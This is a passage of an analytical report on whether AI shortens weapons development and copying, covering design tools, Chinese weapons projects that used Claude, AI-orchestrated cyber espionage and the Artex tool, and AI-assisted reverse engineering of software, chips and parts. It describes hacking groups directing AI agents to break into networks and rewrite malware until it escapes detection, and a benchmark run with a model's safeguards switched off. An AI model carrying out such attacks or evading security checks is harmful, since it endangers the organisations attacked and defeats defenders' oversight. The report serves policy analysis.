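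Other speakers at the workshop reported more mixed results. Language models were good at tidying lists of requirements but struggled to extract precise requirements from old documents. In another test, models often wrote invalid code in an engineering language even when they had its documentation. Celedon Solutions, by contrast, presented a tool intended to build a complete system model in under 20 minutes, a job that takes hundreds of hours by hand. It also predicted, without offering evidence, that AI agents would engineer, test and manufacture systems 1,000 times faster than today.

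### Physical testing and certification

AI can speed up physical testing when the product is small and cheap. At Peking University, researchers connected 11 robotic workstations into a production line for solar cells. An AI model generates a recipe, robots build the cells, and the model uses the results to generate the next recipe. The line has made 50,000 cells, according to Xinhua. No state could build and test 50,000 fighter jets, though the method might work for a sensor or a battery inside one.

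Rocket engines are closer to weapons. In ITBear's *AI赋能科研新突破* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, the head of a Beijing research institute says that AI has made its calculations about a thousand times faster and cut the cycle from idea to physical verification to two weeks. Both figures are developer-reported. The two-week cycle is the most striking figure for any stage that includes hardware, but a first physical check does not show that an engine will work reliably after months in storage. ITBear's *卡内基梅隆大学跨界创新* (2026) describes a rocket at Carnegie Mellon University that flew successfully after AI had led its design and manufacture. The flight shows that such a design can work, but it does not show how much time AI saved.

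The evidence that AI saves time is weakest for certification, in which an authority accepts that a weapon is safe and performs as required. AI can draft the compliance papers, but the authority also wants test results. When AI is part of the weapon, it may add to the work. The SERC workshop concluded that AI systems need to be certified as rigorously as other critical systems, and also need tests that deliberately search for hidden failures. A drone with AI guidance could therefore take longer to certify than the simpler drone it replaces.

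### The Chinese reports of "years to months"

In 2026, reports circulated that Chinese defence scientists had used AI to cut some development times from years to months. *AI is massively increasing China’s new weapon development speed*, published by Observatorio Global UDLAP at a Mexican university, summarises a South China Morning Post article of 27 May. The article was based on a study by Chongqing University researchers in *Acta Armamentarii*, a Chinese journal of defence engineering.

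The researchers built ChatBearing, an AI agent that designs rolling bearings, the parts that let a shaft turn with little friction. It calculates the loads, chooses a bearing using a database of thousands of records, and predicts how long the bearing will last. It cut the time for this task from several hours to under three minutes. The researchers tried it on gearboxes for helicopter tail rotors and wind turbines, and on electric-car drivetrains. These times cover only the design of a bearing, not making it, testing it, or developing the helicopter around it.

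Suppose a gearbox has 20 bearings and an engineer needs four hours for each. ChatBearing would save about 79 hours, or two working weeks. Over ten redesigns, it would save almost five months if nothing else delayed the engineers between versions. The study didn't show a saving like this for any weapon.

Some reports of development in "months" may describe small projects. *China's Military AI Wish List*, by the Georgetown University research centre CSET, finds that the Chinese military's requests for AI systems often have small budgets and timelines of three to six months. CSET takes this as a sign that the military is experimenting and building prototypes. Building a prototype in six months doesn't show that the weapon used to take years to develop.

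Chen's earlier South China Morning Post article, *AI on its way to replacing humans in hypersonic weapon design*, describes a system that trained itself to analyse wind-tunnel experiments, which were producing far more data as Chinese research moved to higher speeds. Analysing experiments is only one task in designing a weapon, but this headline also suggests that AI was close to taking over the designers' job.

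Secrecy also limits the gains. Observatorio Global UDLAP says language models in China mostly cannot be used in sensitive weapons work, because the defence sector keeps its networks physically separate from the internet. China would need a separate AI infrastructure for classified work. This obstacle will probably shrink, since open-weight models can run on closed networks. At the SERC workshop, an engineer from Collins Aerospace presented a tool that runs such models offline on ordinary computers for this purpose.

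### Two Chinese projects that used Claude

Anthropic's threat report shows more directly what weapons developers do with AI, because the company could see their work on its own platform. One China-based user worked on a system to defend ships against torpedoes. Anthropic believes the user was connected to a Chinese defence manufacturer that hoped to sell the system to the Chinese navy.

The user had Claude draft a specification for the fire-control system, which aims the defensive weapon and times its response. Claude also wrote a technical proposal of more than 200 pages and a briefing for executives. The user told Claude to review each draft as a hostile expert, then used the criticism to improve the next version. Claude wrote parts of the fire-control software and a plan for testing them.

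The work is well documented, and Anthropic says AI shortened the time needed for compliance documents, software and review, but it gives no times to support this. Mock review probably helps most with gaps and contradictions in a document, but it can't show how the weapon behaves at sea. The specification was meant to win a manufacturer's approval to go on to certification and operational testing, so the user hadn't yet reached the stages where AI has saved the least time.

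Another China-based user built software for electronic warfare, which means detecting, jamming or deceiving an enemy's radar and communications. Anthropic links this user to Chinese research institutions, including the army's Academy of Military Sciences. The user built about 16 modules with Claude and went through 12 versions of the software. It estimated what an opponent's radars could detect and how well jamming would work against them, and it ranked targets for attack. Partway through the project, the user changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan.

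Software like this needs no factory, so it could reach users much sooner than an anti-torpedo weapon. But the quality of its advice depends on its information about real radars, which 12 rounds of programming do not improve. Anthropic doesn't show that either project produced a weapon in service. It also says that the developers in its weapons cases already had expertise in the hardware and access to it, so these cases show AI helping specialists with software and documents, not supplying the rest of a weapons industry.

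### What the savings might add up to

No published study gives the time AI saves on a whole weapon, but a rough calculation shows how much the slow stages matter. The table describes an imaginary weapon that takes ten years to get from an idea to a certified design, not counting production. The 70 per cent saving on documents comes from Bradshaw. The table also assumes that AI halves the time for concept search, simulation and software and saves none on testing and certification, but both assumptions are guesses.

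| Stage | Best evidence that AI saves time | Years without AI | Years with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept search | Developer-reported, no figure | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Simulation | Developer-reported, no figure | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Control software | Asserted; ability measured in simulation | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Documentation and review | Developer-reported, 45–70% | 1.5 | 0.45 |
| Physical testing | Developer-reported, for rocket engines | 2.5 | 2.5 |
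| Certification | Asserted, for paperwork only | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| **Total** | | **10.0** | **6.7** |

On these assumptions, AI saves a third of the time. Even if it eliminated the first four stages, the weapon would still take four years. The true saving could be smaller, because engineers often write documents while they wait for tests, and writing those faster doesn't finish the weapon sooner. It could be larger if good simulations let engineers skip some tests, or if newer models do better than the 2025 prototypes behind Bradshaw's figure. For a weapon that is mostly software, the saving should be well above a third.

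Official figures don't yet show any such gain. GAO found that the average time to deliver a major American weapon had risen again in 2026. Many of these programmes began long before today's AI, so the rise doesn't show that AI fails to help. But better software tools would not remove some of the causes GAO found. Managers had set overly optimistic schedules, and some had put technologies that needed more development into programmes meant to finish in five years.

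AI may also slow the leader down later. Pasman says AI coding agents are "pretty good" at work that junior developers used to do, and worries that new engineers will lose the tasks that would have taught them their trade. If she is right, AI could speed up this generation of weapons but leave fewer experienced people to invent the next one.

### Whether AI helps inventors or copiers more

A third off the leader's time would lengthen its lead only if AI saved the follower less. There are two opposing arguments about this.

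One argument is that AI saves inventors more time than it saves copiers, because AI is good at generating and comparing options and inventors have more of them to go through. The inventor of a jam-resistant drone may have to consider dozens of ways to guide it, most of which will fail, while a copier already knows which one worked.

The opposing argument is that AI helps copiers more because they know what they are trying to build. A copier who knows a drone's range, weight and accuracy can compare each attempt with those figures. AI agents work best when they can try something, get a score and try again. An inventor often can't score an idea without building it, and may not know what the weapon should do.

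Both arguments can be correct, because they are about different parts of the same calculation:

share of time saved = share of the work that AI speeds up × (1 − 1 ÷ how many times faster it becomes)

Suppose search makes up 60 per cent of an inventor's work and AI makes it twice as fast. The inventor saves 30 per cent of the total time. Suppose working out the design is only 30 per cent of a copier's work, but AI makes it ten times as fast because every attempt gets a score. The copier saves 27 per cent, almost as much as the inventor. If working out the design were 40 per cent of the copier's work, the copier would save 36 per cent, more than the inventor.

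Most of the results so far come from tasks with a clear test of success, such as choosing a bearing or steering a simulated drone. This supports the idea that AI works best when it can check its answers. But inventors often have clear tests too, so it doesn't follow that copiers gain more. The models in the drone simulations, for example, got a score after every launch even though they weren't copying anyone's software.

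Knowing what performance to aim for can also help a copier less than it seems. Knowing how faintly a stealth fighter shows up on radar helps only if the copier can measure its own aircraft just as precisely. Soviet scientists had a diagram of a working atomic bomb and still had to redo the experiments. A known target therefore helps most with weapons whose performance is easy to check, like small drones and software.

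The Department of War's most ambitious promise about speed also involves weapons that already exist. Its Open Arsenal project aims to turn technical intelligence, largely information about foreign weapons, into American weapons "in hours not years". This is only a goal, and it covers countermeasures as well as copies, but it suggests that even a leading military expects large gains from responding to what others have already built.

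An experiment with a harmless product, such as a pump, could test the two arguments against each other. Some engineers would get a written description of what the pump must do, and others would get a competitor's pump to match. Half of each group would use AI, and every design would have to pass the same physical test. The experiment would measure whether AI saved the inventors or the copiers a larger share of their time.

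The experimenters could then give some inventors a simulator that scores each design automatically. If this raised AI's benefit to inventors to match its benefit to copiers, the known target would matter mainly because it makes designs easy to check. A leader could then gain much of the copier's advantage by investing in better simulators and test ranges. The argument from search would look stronger if AI helped inventors more than copiers even without the simulator, and helped them most when the description left the most options open.

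A pump has far fewer parts than a fighter jet, so researchers would also need dated records of each stage of real projects, from before and after engineers began using AI. A defence ministry has such records for its own new weapons, but for copying it would have to rely on intelligence about its rivals or on companies that routinely copy competitors' products.

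## How AI changes the theft of weapons designs

AI has made it faster to break into computer networks and to sort the files that hackers copy from them. There is much less evidence that it has helped any country field a copied weapon sooner.

### Where spies used to get stuck

A hacker who wants weapon designs has to find an organisation that holds them, get into its network and copy the files. Analysts then sort and translate the files and pass the useful ones to engineers. AI can speed up each of these steps, but speeding up a step shortens the whole job only if that step was holding up the others.

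Large intelligence services had already automated much of the work of finding targets, so this was probably not their main difficulty. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) describes QScan, a scanning network that a Chinese contractor group built without AI agents. The group was active from 2018 to 2026 and worked for a company whose clients included China's Ministry of State Security and the Chinese army. The group's victims included three US Department of Energy national laboratories, according to an FBI affidavit cited in CBS 58's *US says Chinese hackers hit hospitals, NASA, Senate and more*. Some of the department's laboratories design nuclear weapons, but the affidavit doesn't name the three.

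Anthropic names two scarce resources needed to break into a network, which are working attacks on software flaws and skilled people to carry them out. A small country might have had neither, but China clearly had both. Its problem was the volume of what it stole. If the average file in the fifty terabytes of Pentagon data it took was one megabyte and an analyst needed five minutes for each, reading them all would have taken 2,000 analysts about a year. Most of the files were probably irrelevant, but someone still had to work out which ones.

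The main obstacle for a less experienced thief was probably getting in, while for a major power it was more likely the work after the theft.

| Step | Main limit before AI | What AI now does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding targets | Small, for states with automated scanners | Researches more targets at once | Decide whose secrets matter |
| Getting in | Skilled hackers and working attacks | Writes and runs much of the attack | Direct the AI and correct it |
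| Taking data | Staying unnoticed | Selects and copies files in bulk | Review what it takes |
| Sorting and translating | Analysts who know the language and the subject | Organises, summarises and scores files | Check for errors and omissions |
| Passing files to engineers | Secrecy, and the skill of the receiving industry | Helps to explain how a product works | Build, test and manufacture |

Most hackers have used AI for the early steps of an attack. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these users, 69 per cent had Claude help develop attack tools, but only 6.5 per cent used it to move between computers inside a victim's network. Getting data out of the network made up 2.8 per cent of the recorded activity, though more than half of the users had sought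 help with collecting data from individual computers. The Google Threat Intelligence Group (2026) also found gains in early steps, such as researching targets, deceiving staff and writing malicious software.

Hackers have since given AI more of the later work. In most of the operations in Anthropic's September 2026 report, AI carried out or coordinated the attack, while people chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data. Anthropic picked these cases because they were notable, so they don't represent hackers in general.

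### What hackers have achieved with AI

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) disclosed an operation that the company had found and stopped. The hackers, whom Anthropic suspected of working for the Chinese state, targeted about 30 organisations and broke into several. Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, according to Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* (2025).

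If people had to do only 10 to 20 per cent of the work, the same team could attack five to ten times as many organisations. This assumes that automating a given share of the work saves the same share of people's time, which Anthropic's figure doesn't establish. The estimate also counts attempts, and most of the 30 seem to have failed. The victims that Guru and colleagues mention were government bodies and critical infrastructure, not weapons makers. Their analysis found that the hackers used about as many techniques as many medium-risk users did. The hackers differed in that their AI linked the stages of the attack and decided for itself which data to collect.

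The theft of the drone vision kit is much closer to weapons copying. Anthropic calls the Russia-linked group behind it GTG-20006 and identified more than 20 of its targets, including ministries, intelligence bodies, embassies and defence companies, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The group copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components. It used AI to extract and organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data, and people stepped in mainly to adjust the automated work.

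The group analysed the kit in several days, which seems quick, but Anthropic does not estimate how long the same people would have needed without AI. A software development kit is also easier to understand than most stolen files, because companies write them for programmers who did not build the product. Anthropic does not report that a Russian manufacturer has made anything from the kit.

The most recent case involves several breaches of US federal networks. On 4 December 2026, Dustin Volz, Julian E. Barnes and Glenn Thrush reported in The New York Times that US officials thought hackers tied to China were most likely responsible. The hackers had used Artex, an AI tool that a Chinese engineer released in the summer of 2026 to help organisations test their defences. *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the Times report, including its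 caution that the significance of the breaches was unclear.

*China-Linked Hackers Used AI to Breach CIA and FBI Systems, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) describes the CIA system as an unclassified one for intelligence analysis, although the headline of The Jerusalem Post's *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches* calls the systems classified. The hackers also reached networks at the Agriculture Department and the FBI's national database of criminal records. None of these is an obvious place to keep weapon designs.

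Hackers have also used Artex against defence and semiconductor companies, according to an FBI alert of 13 November. Greig (2026) reports in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* that some intrusions went from choosing a target to privileged access in under three hours. Morris reports in *Chinese Hackers Are Running AI Inside Stolen Networks* that, according to Google, some China-linked campaigns now take less than six hours.

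Joe Lin, who runs Twenty, an American company that develops offensive hacking tools, says of Artex that, in exchange for speed, "you're trading off on stealth, and you're trading off on depth". Both matter more for weapon designs than for most other secrets. A thief needs depth because a complete design consists of many files, often spread over several companies, and stealth because an owner who notices the theft can change the design or prepare for the copy.

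A fast attack suits data that is useful in bulk, such as personnel records. In July 2026, an AI tool with up to eight agents spent four days attacking Taiwanese government systems. Lee cites research by the Israeli security firm Dream, which found that the tool took over at least 85 accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records.

AI attacks can be hard to detect. When security software detected GTG-20006's malicious programs, the group's AI agents rewrote them until they escaped detection. A state could use AI this way to stay inside a design bureau's network for longer.

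### Who was behind the attacks

China denies the accusations. Liu Pengyu, a spokesman for its embassy in Washington, rejected the Artex allegations, and the embassy also rejected Google's. When the Justice Department blamed the QScan operation on a Chinese company in August 2026, Beijing again denied that it engages in hacking, according to Semafor's *US blames Chinese company for NASA, DOJ hacks* (2026).

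Outsiders can't settle the Artex dispute because there is too little public information to verify either the Times report or the denials. The Times relied on US officials and outside experts, Reuters could not verify its report, and as of 5 December none of the agencies involved had publicly confirmed who was responsible.

AI also weakens some of the clues that investigators use to identify attackers. Criminals and states both run Artex, so finding it on a network does not show who is responsible. Unusual skill used to point to a state, but Anthropic says sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who carried out an attack.

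Its case of a Chinese-speaking group in Changsha shows how hard such a judgement can be. The group targeted about fifty organisations, including foreign governments, and built a system to collect, summarise and score public military documents. Anthropic describes the operation as espionage, but two members were undergraduates, one of them was interviewing for a hacking job at a Chinese security company, and the group carried out hands-on break-ins only against victims in China.

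News reports may also overstate what hackers achieved. Semafor wrote that the QScan hackers had gained access to the Federal Reserve, the Senate and NASA. The affidavit that CBS 58 describes lists all three only as "targeted", and uses "victims" only for organisations the hackers had broken into.

Other thefts have gone unnoticed. Just Security points out that the November 2025 campaign came to light only because the hackers used a proprietary model, whose developer could see what they were doing. Hackers who run open-weight models avoid this monitoring. Google found hackers installing such models on cloud networks they had broken into. The Taiwanese security firm TeamT5 says that Chinese state-affiliated groups more than doubled their volume of attacks after handing some of the work to DeepSeek and other open models.

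The published cases therefore overrepresent hackers who used American models or noisy tools, and careful thieves of weapon designs are among the least likely to appear in them. Measured trends, by contrast, can overstate the threat. Guru and colleagues found that the share of users who posed at least a medium risk rose from 33 to 56 per cent between the first and second halves of their study, but they say better detection may explain part of the rise.

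### Whether attackers or defenders have gained more

Owners can use the same AI as thieves to find flaws in their software first. *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025), published on Schneier on Security, argues that AI lets more people do difficult security research and frees experts for problems that need creativity. Owners have some advantages over thieves because they can search their own source code, which outsiders usually cannot see, and can do so before they release the software.

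AI has become very good at exploiting software flaws. CERT-EU's *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now* cites a test in which AI agents try to exploit real, critical flaws. The best agents succeeded 13 per cent of the time at first, and less than a year later OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex reached 90 per cent. Attackers and defenders can both use this ability, so which side gains more depends on how quickly each acts on the flaws it finds.

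Attackers have usually exploited flaws faster than companies have repaired them. Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026) reports that one attacker needed nine hours to build a working attack from a newly disclosed flaw and target government customers of the security firm Dream. The median company took 43 days to repair critical flaws in 2025, up from 32 days in 2024. This comparison exaggerates the difference because the nine hours come from a single fast attack. But even an attacker who took ten times as long would have had more than five weeks before the median company repaired the flaw.

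Finding more flaws does not help software owners who can't fix them fast enough. CERT-EU reports that XBOW, an automated security tester, submitted nearly 1,060 flaw reports in the first half of 2025. Software owners had confirmed and resolved 130 of them, about one in eight.

CyberScoop reports that Booz Allen Hamilton, a US federal contractor, also concluded that attackers had adopted AI faster than governments and companies had adopted it for defence. The company benefits from this message because it sells cyber defence, but the FBI's actions suggest the same thing. The bureau began Countershift, a 90-day campaign to help organisations withstand fast AI attacks (Otto, 2026, *FBI’s Countershift cyber campaign focuses on thwarting attackers’ use of AI tools*). The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026) advises organisations to let their systems cut off intruders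 automatically and have staff review the decision afterwards. The noise that Artex makes could then become a real weakness, because systems could respond to an alarm before a person reviewed it.

By the end of 2026, AI had probably helped attackers more than defenders on ordinary company networks. The evidence is weaker for the networks that hold the most secret designs. An expert quoted in Breaking Defense (2025) doubted that AI agents would necessarily make well-secured government networks easier to enter, but expected badly secured organisations to suffer.

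A leader is still exposed if its suppliers hold copies of its designs. The FBI warns that Artex agents can map which organisations trust each other and get in through the weaker ones. Anthropic describes a criminal case in which hackers broke into one software provider and extracted data belonging to about 200 of its customers. GTG-20006 likewise targeted companies that make drone components.

Complex weapons have more suppliers to steal from, but each supplier holds a smaller part of the design. A thief who breaks into the firm that makes a fighter's landing gear learns little about the engine. A small drone may depend on one company's vision software, so a single theft can reveal much of what makes it effective. Attacks on suppliers therefore threaten a lead in simple, software-heavy weapons more than a lead in fighters or submarines.

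Defenders can also use AI to plant false designs. A model could produce hundreds of variants of a drawing, each with a plausible error in a tolerance or a material, and the owner could leave them where only an intruder would look. The thief's engineers would have to test every important number before trusting any of the files. A thief could use AI to look for contradictions between documents, but would find none in a false set that AI had made consistent. A company that plants false designs has to make sure its own staff never build from them. It also has good reason to keep the practice secret, so outsiders can't tell how common it is.

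### Whether more theft means a shorter lag

Faster theft alone can't save a country much time in copying a weapon. Suppose a country needs six years to match a rival's weapon and spends six months of that stealing and sorting the plans. If AI made both steps instantaneous, the country would save at most six months, or one-twelfth of the total. To save more, it would have to get files it couldn't have obtained before or make better use of the ones it has.

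Sorting stolen files better might help a spy agency more than stealing more of them. If only 2.8 per cent of stolen items are very valuable, as in the East German files, 1,000 items would include 28 of them. Analysts who had time to read only 100 items, picked at random, would find about three of the 28. If AI ranked the items perfectly, the same analysts could find all 28.

No real system would rank that well, partly because the value of a file depends on what the engineers are missing. A fighter engine's test records might be worth more to them than its drawings, and a hacker may not know this. AI would help most if the engineers could search the files themselves, but an intelligence service that wants to protect its sources may not let them. Semafor reports that the QScan contractors sold stolen information to China's intelligence services, so there was at least one organisation between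 the hackers and anyone who might build something.

Stolen files also go out of date. If a drone maker changes its guidance software every few months, a follower that needs a year to copy the stolen version will field something the maker has already replaced. GTG-20006 partly avoided this problem by obtaining details of a product that its maker had not yet announced. A follower with such information can start copying before the original enters service, which could shorten the lag considerably. But the follower could also spend money on a product that the maker later cancels.

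A stolen design can hurt the leading country even if nobody copies it. Russian engineers who understand how a drone recognises its targets might find ways to hide vehicles from it or confuse its camera. The drone would then be less effective in battle, and the capability gap would narrow. New camouflage can take far less time to develop than a new drone, so this may be the quickest military use of the stolen design.

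Some officials are confident that theft has already made a large difference. David Shedd, a former acting director of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, told a congressional committee in June 2026 that China's campaign had been "instrumental in propelling China's rapid economic and military rise" (Magnier 2026, *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI*). The campaign he described included academic collaboration and commercial investment as well as spying, so even if his claim is right, it doesn't show how much hacking contributed. It also doesn't establish how many years China saved on any weapon.

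With today's AI, Chinese analysts could have searched the stolen stealth fighter designs far more quickly, but the J-20's makers would still have needed engines and factories precise enough to build the plane. Those obstacles are much smaller for a drone's vision software, so AI-assisted theft could plausibly save a larger share of the time needed to copy it.

Investigators could test whether stealing the vision kit saved Russia design time by comparing it with the vision systems in Russian drones, which Ukrainian forces regularly recover. If the same unusual design choices appeared in those drones within months of the theft, it probably saved Russia some time. Investigators would also have to rule out that Russian engineers had taken the same features from a captured drone.

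## Copying from captured hardware, code and public traces

A follower that can't steal the plans for a weapon may still capture or buy one, or study photographs of one. AI has become very good at explaining a weapon's software. It is less reliable at reading chips and rebuilding parts, and it helps least with working out the manufacturing process, which leaves few traces in the finished weapon.

Suppose the jam-resistant drone comes down and the follower's soldiers recover it nearly intact. To build their own, the follower's engineers have to work out six things.

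| What they need | How they get it from the drone | What AI can add |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | Scan or photograph each part | Turn the scan into a design file that engineers can edit |
| Software | Copy the program from the memory chips | Explain the program or rewrite it as readable code |
| Circuits | Strip a chip layer by layer, or test how it responds to signals | Trace the wires, or design a circuit that responds the same way |
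| Materials | Test samples in a laboratory | Suggest substitutes that should behave alike |
| Tolerances | Measure many examples of the same part | Analyse the measurements, but not replace missing examples |
| Manufacturing process | Look for tool marks, welds and the grain of the metal | Suggest methods for the engineers to try |

### Software

Programmers write in a readable language such as C, and a compiler translates their work into machine code, the numbers that a processor executes. The translation discards names, comments and much of the program's structure. A follower's engineers may want only to understand the program, for instance to find a way to jam the drone. Or they may want code that they can change and run on their own drone, which is harder to produce.

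AI now does very well at understanding programs of moderate size. *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that took experts over 5,000 hours to build. They wrote 19 programs from scratch, so that no model could have seen them in training, and compiled them into 262 versions, many with protections against analysis. Each version came with six tasks, such as working out a secret message format well enough to communicate with the program that used it.

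GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six tasks for 31.5 per cent of the versions on which it produced a gradable result, Claude Fable 5.1 for 26.9 per cent, and GPT-6 Astra for 82.3 per cent. Astra took 18 minutes and cost $13.50 on average, but it often refused on safety grounds, and its rate falls to 57 per cent if every missing result counts as a failure. With its safeguards off and no spending limit, which ordinary customers can't arrange, it solved 88.0 per cent on one try and 99.2 per cent within four.

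The protections cut Claude Fable 5.1's average score from 5.33 out of 6 to 0.32, but lowered the score of Astra, the best model, by only 0.10. Protecting drone software this way may therefore do little to stop a rival with the strongest AI from copying it.

On 69 versions, Astra succeeded on some of its four tries and failed on others, and only the researchers' grader could identify the correct answers. Engineers could check some answers against a working drone, but not against a burnt circuit board. The programs were also much smaller than a fighter jet's software, averaging about 17,000 lines of code rather than millions.

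Rebuilding usable code is less reliable. In *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge", a type of review), Kohli, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested eight AI methods on 500 functions (small, self-contained pieces of a program). They compiled the functions in different ways to get 45,000 samples. Code from the best method passed the original function's tests 58 per cent of the time. On the small processors common in embedded devices, the rate was 41 per cent.

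The results were much worse for languages other than C, such as Ada, which the US defence department commissioned for its own systems. In a smaller test with 50 functions per language, a model recovered working Ada code 1 per cent of the time. When it rewrote the same programs in C instead, it succeeded 13 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent for programs originally written in C. This test used fairly small models, so the strongest ones would probably score higher.

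Even a high success rate for single functions can leave a whole program broken. If each function has a 99 per cent chance of being right, and the errors are independent, a program with 100 functions has only a 37 per cent chance of being entirely right.

Some errors are also hard to notice. In *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less* (2026), Liu, Raff and Micinski examined a function that finds positions in a grid whose last band is narrower than the others. One AI rewrite passed all ten published tests, none of which involved the last band. It matched the original on only 70 of 100 new inputs.

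The same thing happened with functions from real software libraries. With the strongest AI clean-up model, the share of recovered functions that compiled rose from 75 to 90 per cent, but the share that behaved like the original fell from 74 to 62 per cent. Older tools leave visible gaps where they can't resolve something, whereas AI tends to fill them with plausible but made-up code. Guidance software rebuilt this way might pass ordinary tests and then steer a weapon the wrong way in an untested situation.

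To find such errors, engineers would like to run the drone's original software on an ordinary computer, without risking their only drone. AI is still poor at setting this up. *ReproBench* (2026) tested agents on the software of internet-connected devices. The agents gathered information and analysed the software well, but scored 3.7 out of 20 at getting it to run without the device.

Drones may also differ from the devices in such tests. According to *A Multi-Interface Firmware Acquisition and Validation Methodology for Low-Cost Consumer Drones* (2026), the published collections contain mostly software from routers and industrial controllers and little from consumer drones. The paper also warns that analysis suffers when engineers have only an incomplete or damaged copy of the software, which is likely with a crashed drone.

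### Chips

To read a chip, engineers remove its casing, strip away its layers, and photograph each layer with an electron microscope. They join the pictures and trace the wires to get a list of the chip's logic gates and connections. AI helps mainly with the tracing. *SAMSEM* (2026) reports an error rate of 0.62 per cent across 19,088 metal lines, on the 14 chips used to train the model. At that rate, tracing a chip with ten million lines would produce about 62,000 errors for people or other software to find.

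Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026), in another review titled *SoK*, analysed 187 papers on recovering circuit designs and found that manual correction is still unavoidable. Of the chip-reading papers that named a chip generation, most studied chips made with processes introduced between 1999 and 2010. Only four covered the next generation, and none covered the newest. Models also struggle with chips that look different from those they were trained on.

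The slowest parts of the work are physical. Stripping a chip destroys it, and a perfect result takes several samples because mistakes can ruin some of them. A follower with a single crashed drone may not have a spare. The equipment costs millions of dollars, so most practical use is in national security, and intelligence agencies may be well ahead of the published research. The published results are also hard to check. Karadağ and colleagues evaluated 30 sets of tools and data and could reproduce the key results from only seven.

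Engineers can also leave the chip whole, send signals into it, and design a circuit that gives the same responses. In *ChiProgramBench*, Gou, Yang and colleagues (2026) had six AI models try this with 18 circuits, allowing up to six hours per attempt. Only 15.7 per cent of the 648 attempts produced a full copy, meaning a design that gave the right output at the right moment in every hidden test.

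In half of the attempts, the models also received a description of what the circuit was for and what each connection did. This raised the average score from 28.3 to 31.8 per cent but did not raise the share of full copies. Knowing a device's purpose may therefore help a copier less than one would expect, at least when the copier can already test the device freely.

The working copies were usually less efficient than the originals. Of the 102 full copies, only 11 had a better combination of power use, size and speed. A less efficient chip might shorten a drone's flight or require a heavier battery. But the follower may not need to copy the chips in a cheap drone, because it can buy the same ones.

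### Shape and performance

A scanner records a part as a cloud of points on its surface, but a factory needs a design file that gives the part's dimensions and lets engineers change them. *CADReasoner* (2026) describes a model that writes a program to draw the part, compares the drawing with the scan, and corrects the program over several rounds. The model did almost as well on simulated scans with gaps and other flaws as it did on clean data, while two earlier methods did much worse on the flawed scans than on clean data.

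Real scans have more varied flaws. *GenCAD-3D* (2025) scanned real parts in three positions and merged the results. Its model could turn these scans into a design file that, according to the paper, users can adjust or use as the start of a larger design.

It is hard to say how well these methods would work on weapon parts. *CADENA* (2026) notes that existing tests consist mostly of simple shapes. They also score the final shape and not the steps that produce it, so a model can score well even if it assembles a part from the wrong pieces. If an engineer then tried to widen a hole, the rest of the part might change as well.

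Software can reconstruct an object's shape from photographs when no scanner can reach it. For *An aerodynamic measurement system to improve the efficiency of wind turbine rotor* (2025), researchers used 500 frames from a film of a turbine blade to reconstruct its cross-section with an average error of 0.76 millimetres. They first had to stick patterns on the plain white blade because the software needs visible detail, and a rival's weapon will not have such patterns. An error of a tenth of a millimetre can stop a jet engine from working properly, and the average error here was more than seven times that.

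*From Images2Mesh* (2026) comes closer to studying a foreign weapon from afar. It reconstructed the shapes of the International Space Station and a rocket's upper stage from public footage, without a reference model or exact camera positions. Engineers could use a similar reconstruction of an aircraft to simulate airflow and estimate its drag. They would still have to guess its weight, engine thrust and fuel load, which strongly affect its range.

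A stealth aircraft is harder still, because its coating and tiny flaws in its surface affect how it appears on radar. A shape taken from photographs is therefore less useful for building a copy than for planning a defence, where a rough estimate can help.

### What the US Air Force uses AI for

The US Air Force's National Air and Space Intelligence Center has a squadron for "foreign materiel exploitation", the study of weapons and equipment from other countries. Riverside Research's *Augmenting Foreign Materiel Exploitation* describes two prototypes the contractor built for the squadron.

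Forest uses a language model to translate, summarise and label files from recovered data devices. Pandora combines data from the squadron's different reverse-engineering programs so that analysts can search current and past projects. Riverside planned to deploy a version of Pandora at the end of 2025 and to offer Forest to other US services' intelligence centres.

Both tools help with handling documents and data, as do the best-documented savings in weapons invention, but neither rebuilds a weapon. Searching old projects could still save real engineering time, because makers often reuse parts. An analyst who finds last year's report on the same guidance chip doesn't have to study it again. However, Riverside gives no figures for the time saved, and its promise that later AI features will "revolutionize" the process is advertising.

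### Public traces of a microwave weapon

The China-based team studied a truck-mounted microwave weapon without having the weapon itself. Anthropic calls the operation GTG-17003 and says its leader claimed to edit an internal intelligence publication. The team searched more than a dozen databases and ranked the sources by credibility. It also drafted public-disclosure requests for documents to the foreign military office in charge of the programme.

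The team used Claude to estimate how likely each candidate was to be the part that generates the microwaves, and revised the estimates as it learned more. The team also traced the ownership of possible suppliers, although someone had deliberately obscured the supply chain. For senior Chinese officials, the team prepared briefings with appendices of about 45 pages, a separate 23-page report on a foreign military's microwave programmes, and a checklist for another 12 months of monitoring.

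Anthropic does not say whether the team identified the right device. A list of probable suppliers is also much less than the real parts list, which the hackers got when they stole the drone vision kit. But with the right name, a follower could learn where to buy the part, whom to hire or whose network to attack. The follower could also infer the weapon's likely limits, which is enough to start on countermeasures.

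AI changes this work mainly by reducing the labour it takes. In Anthropic's tests with invented social media accounts, a model called Claude Mythos Preview took about 11 minutes to analyse 37,000 words, which a person would need about two and a half hours just to read. The company argues that the effort such study takes often protects people, programmes and facilities more than secrecy does. A leader that relies on facts about a weapon being scattered across tenders, patents and company filings should expect rivals to collect them.

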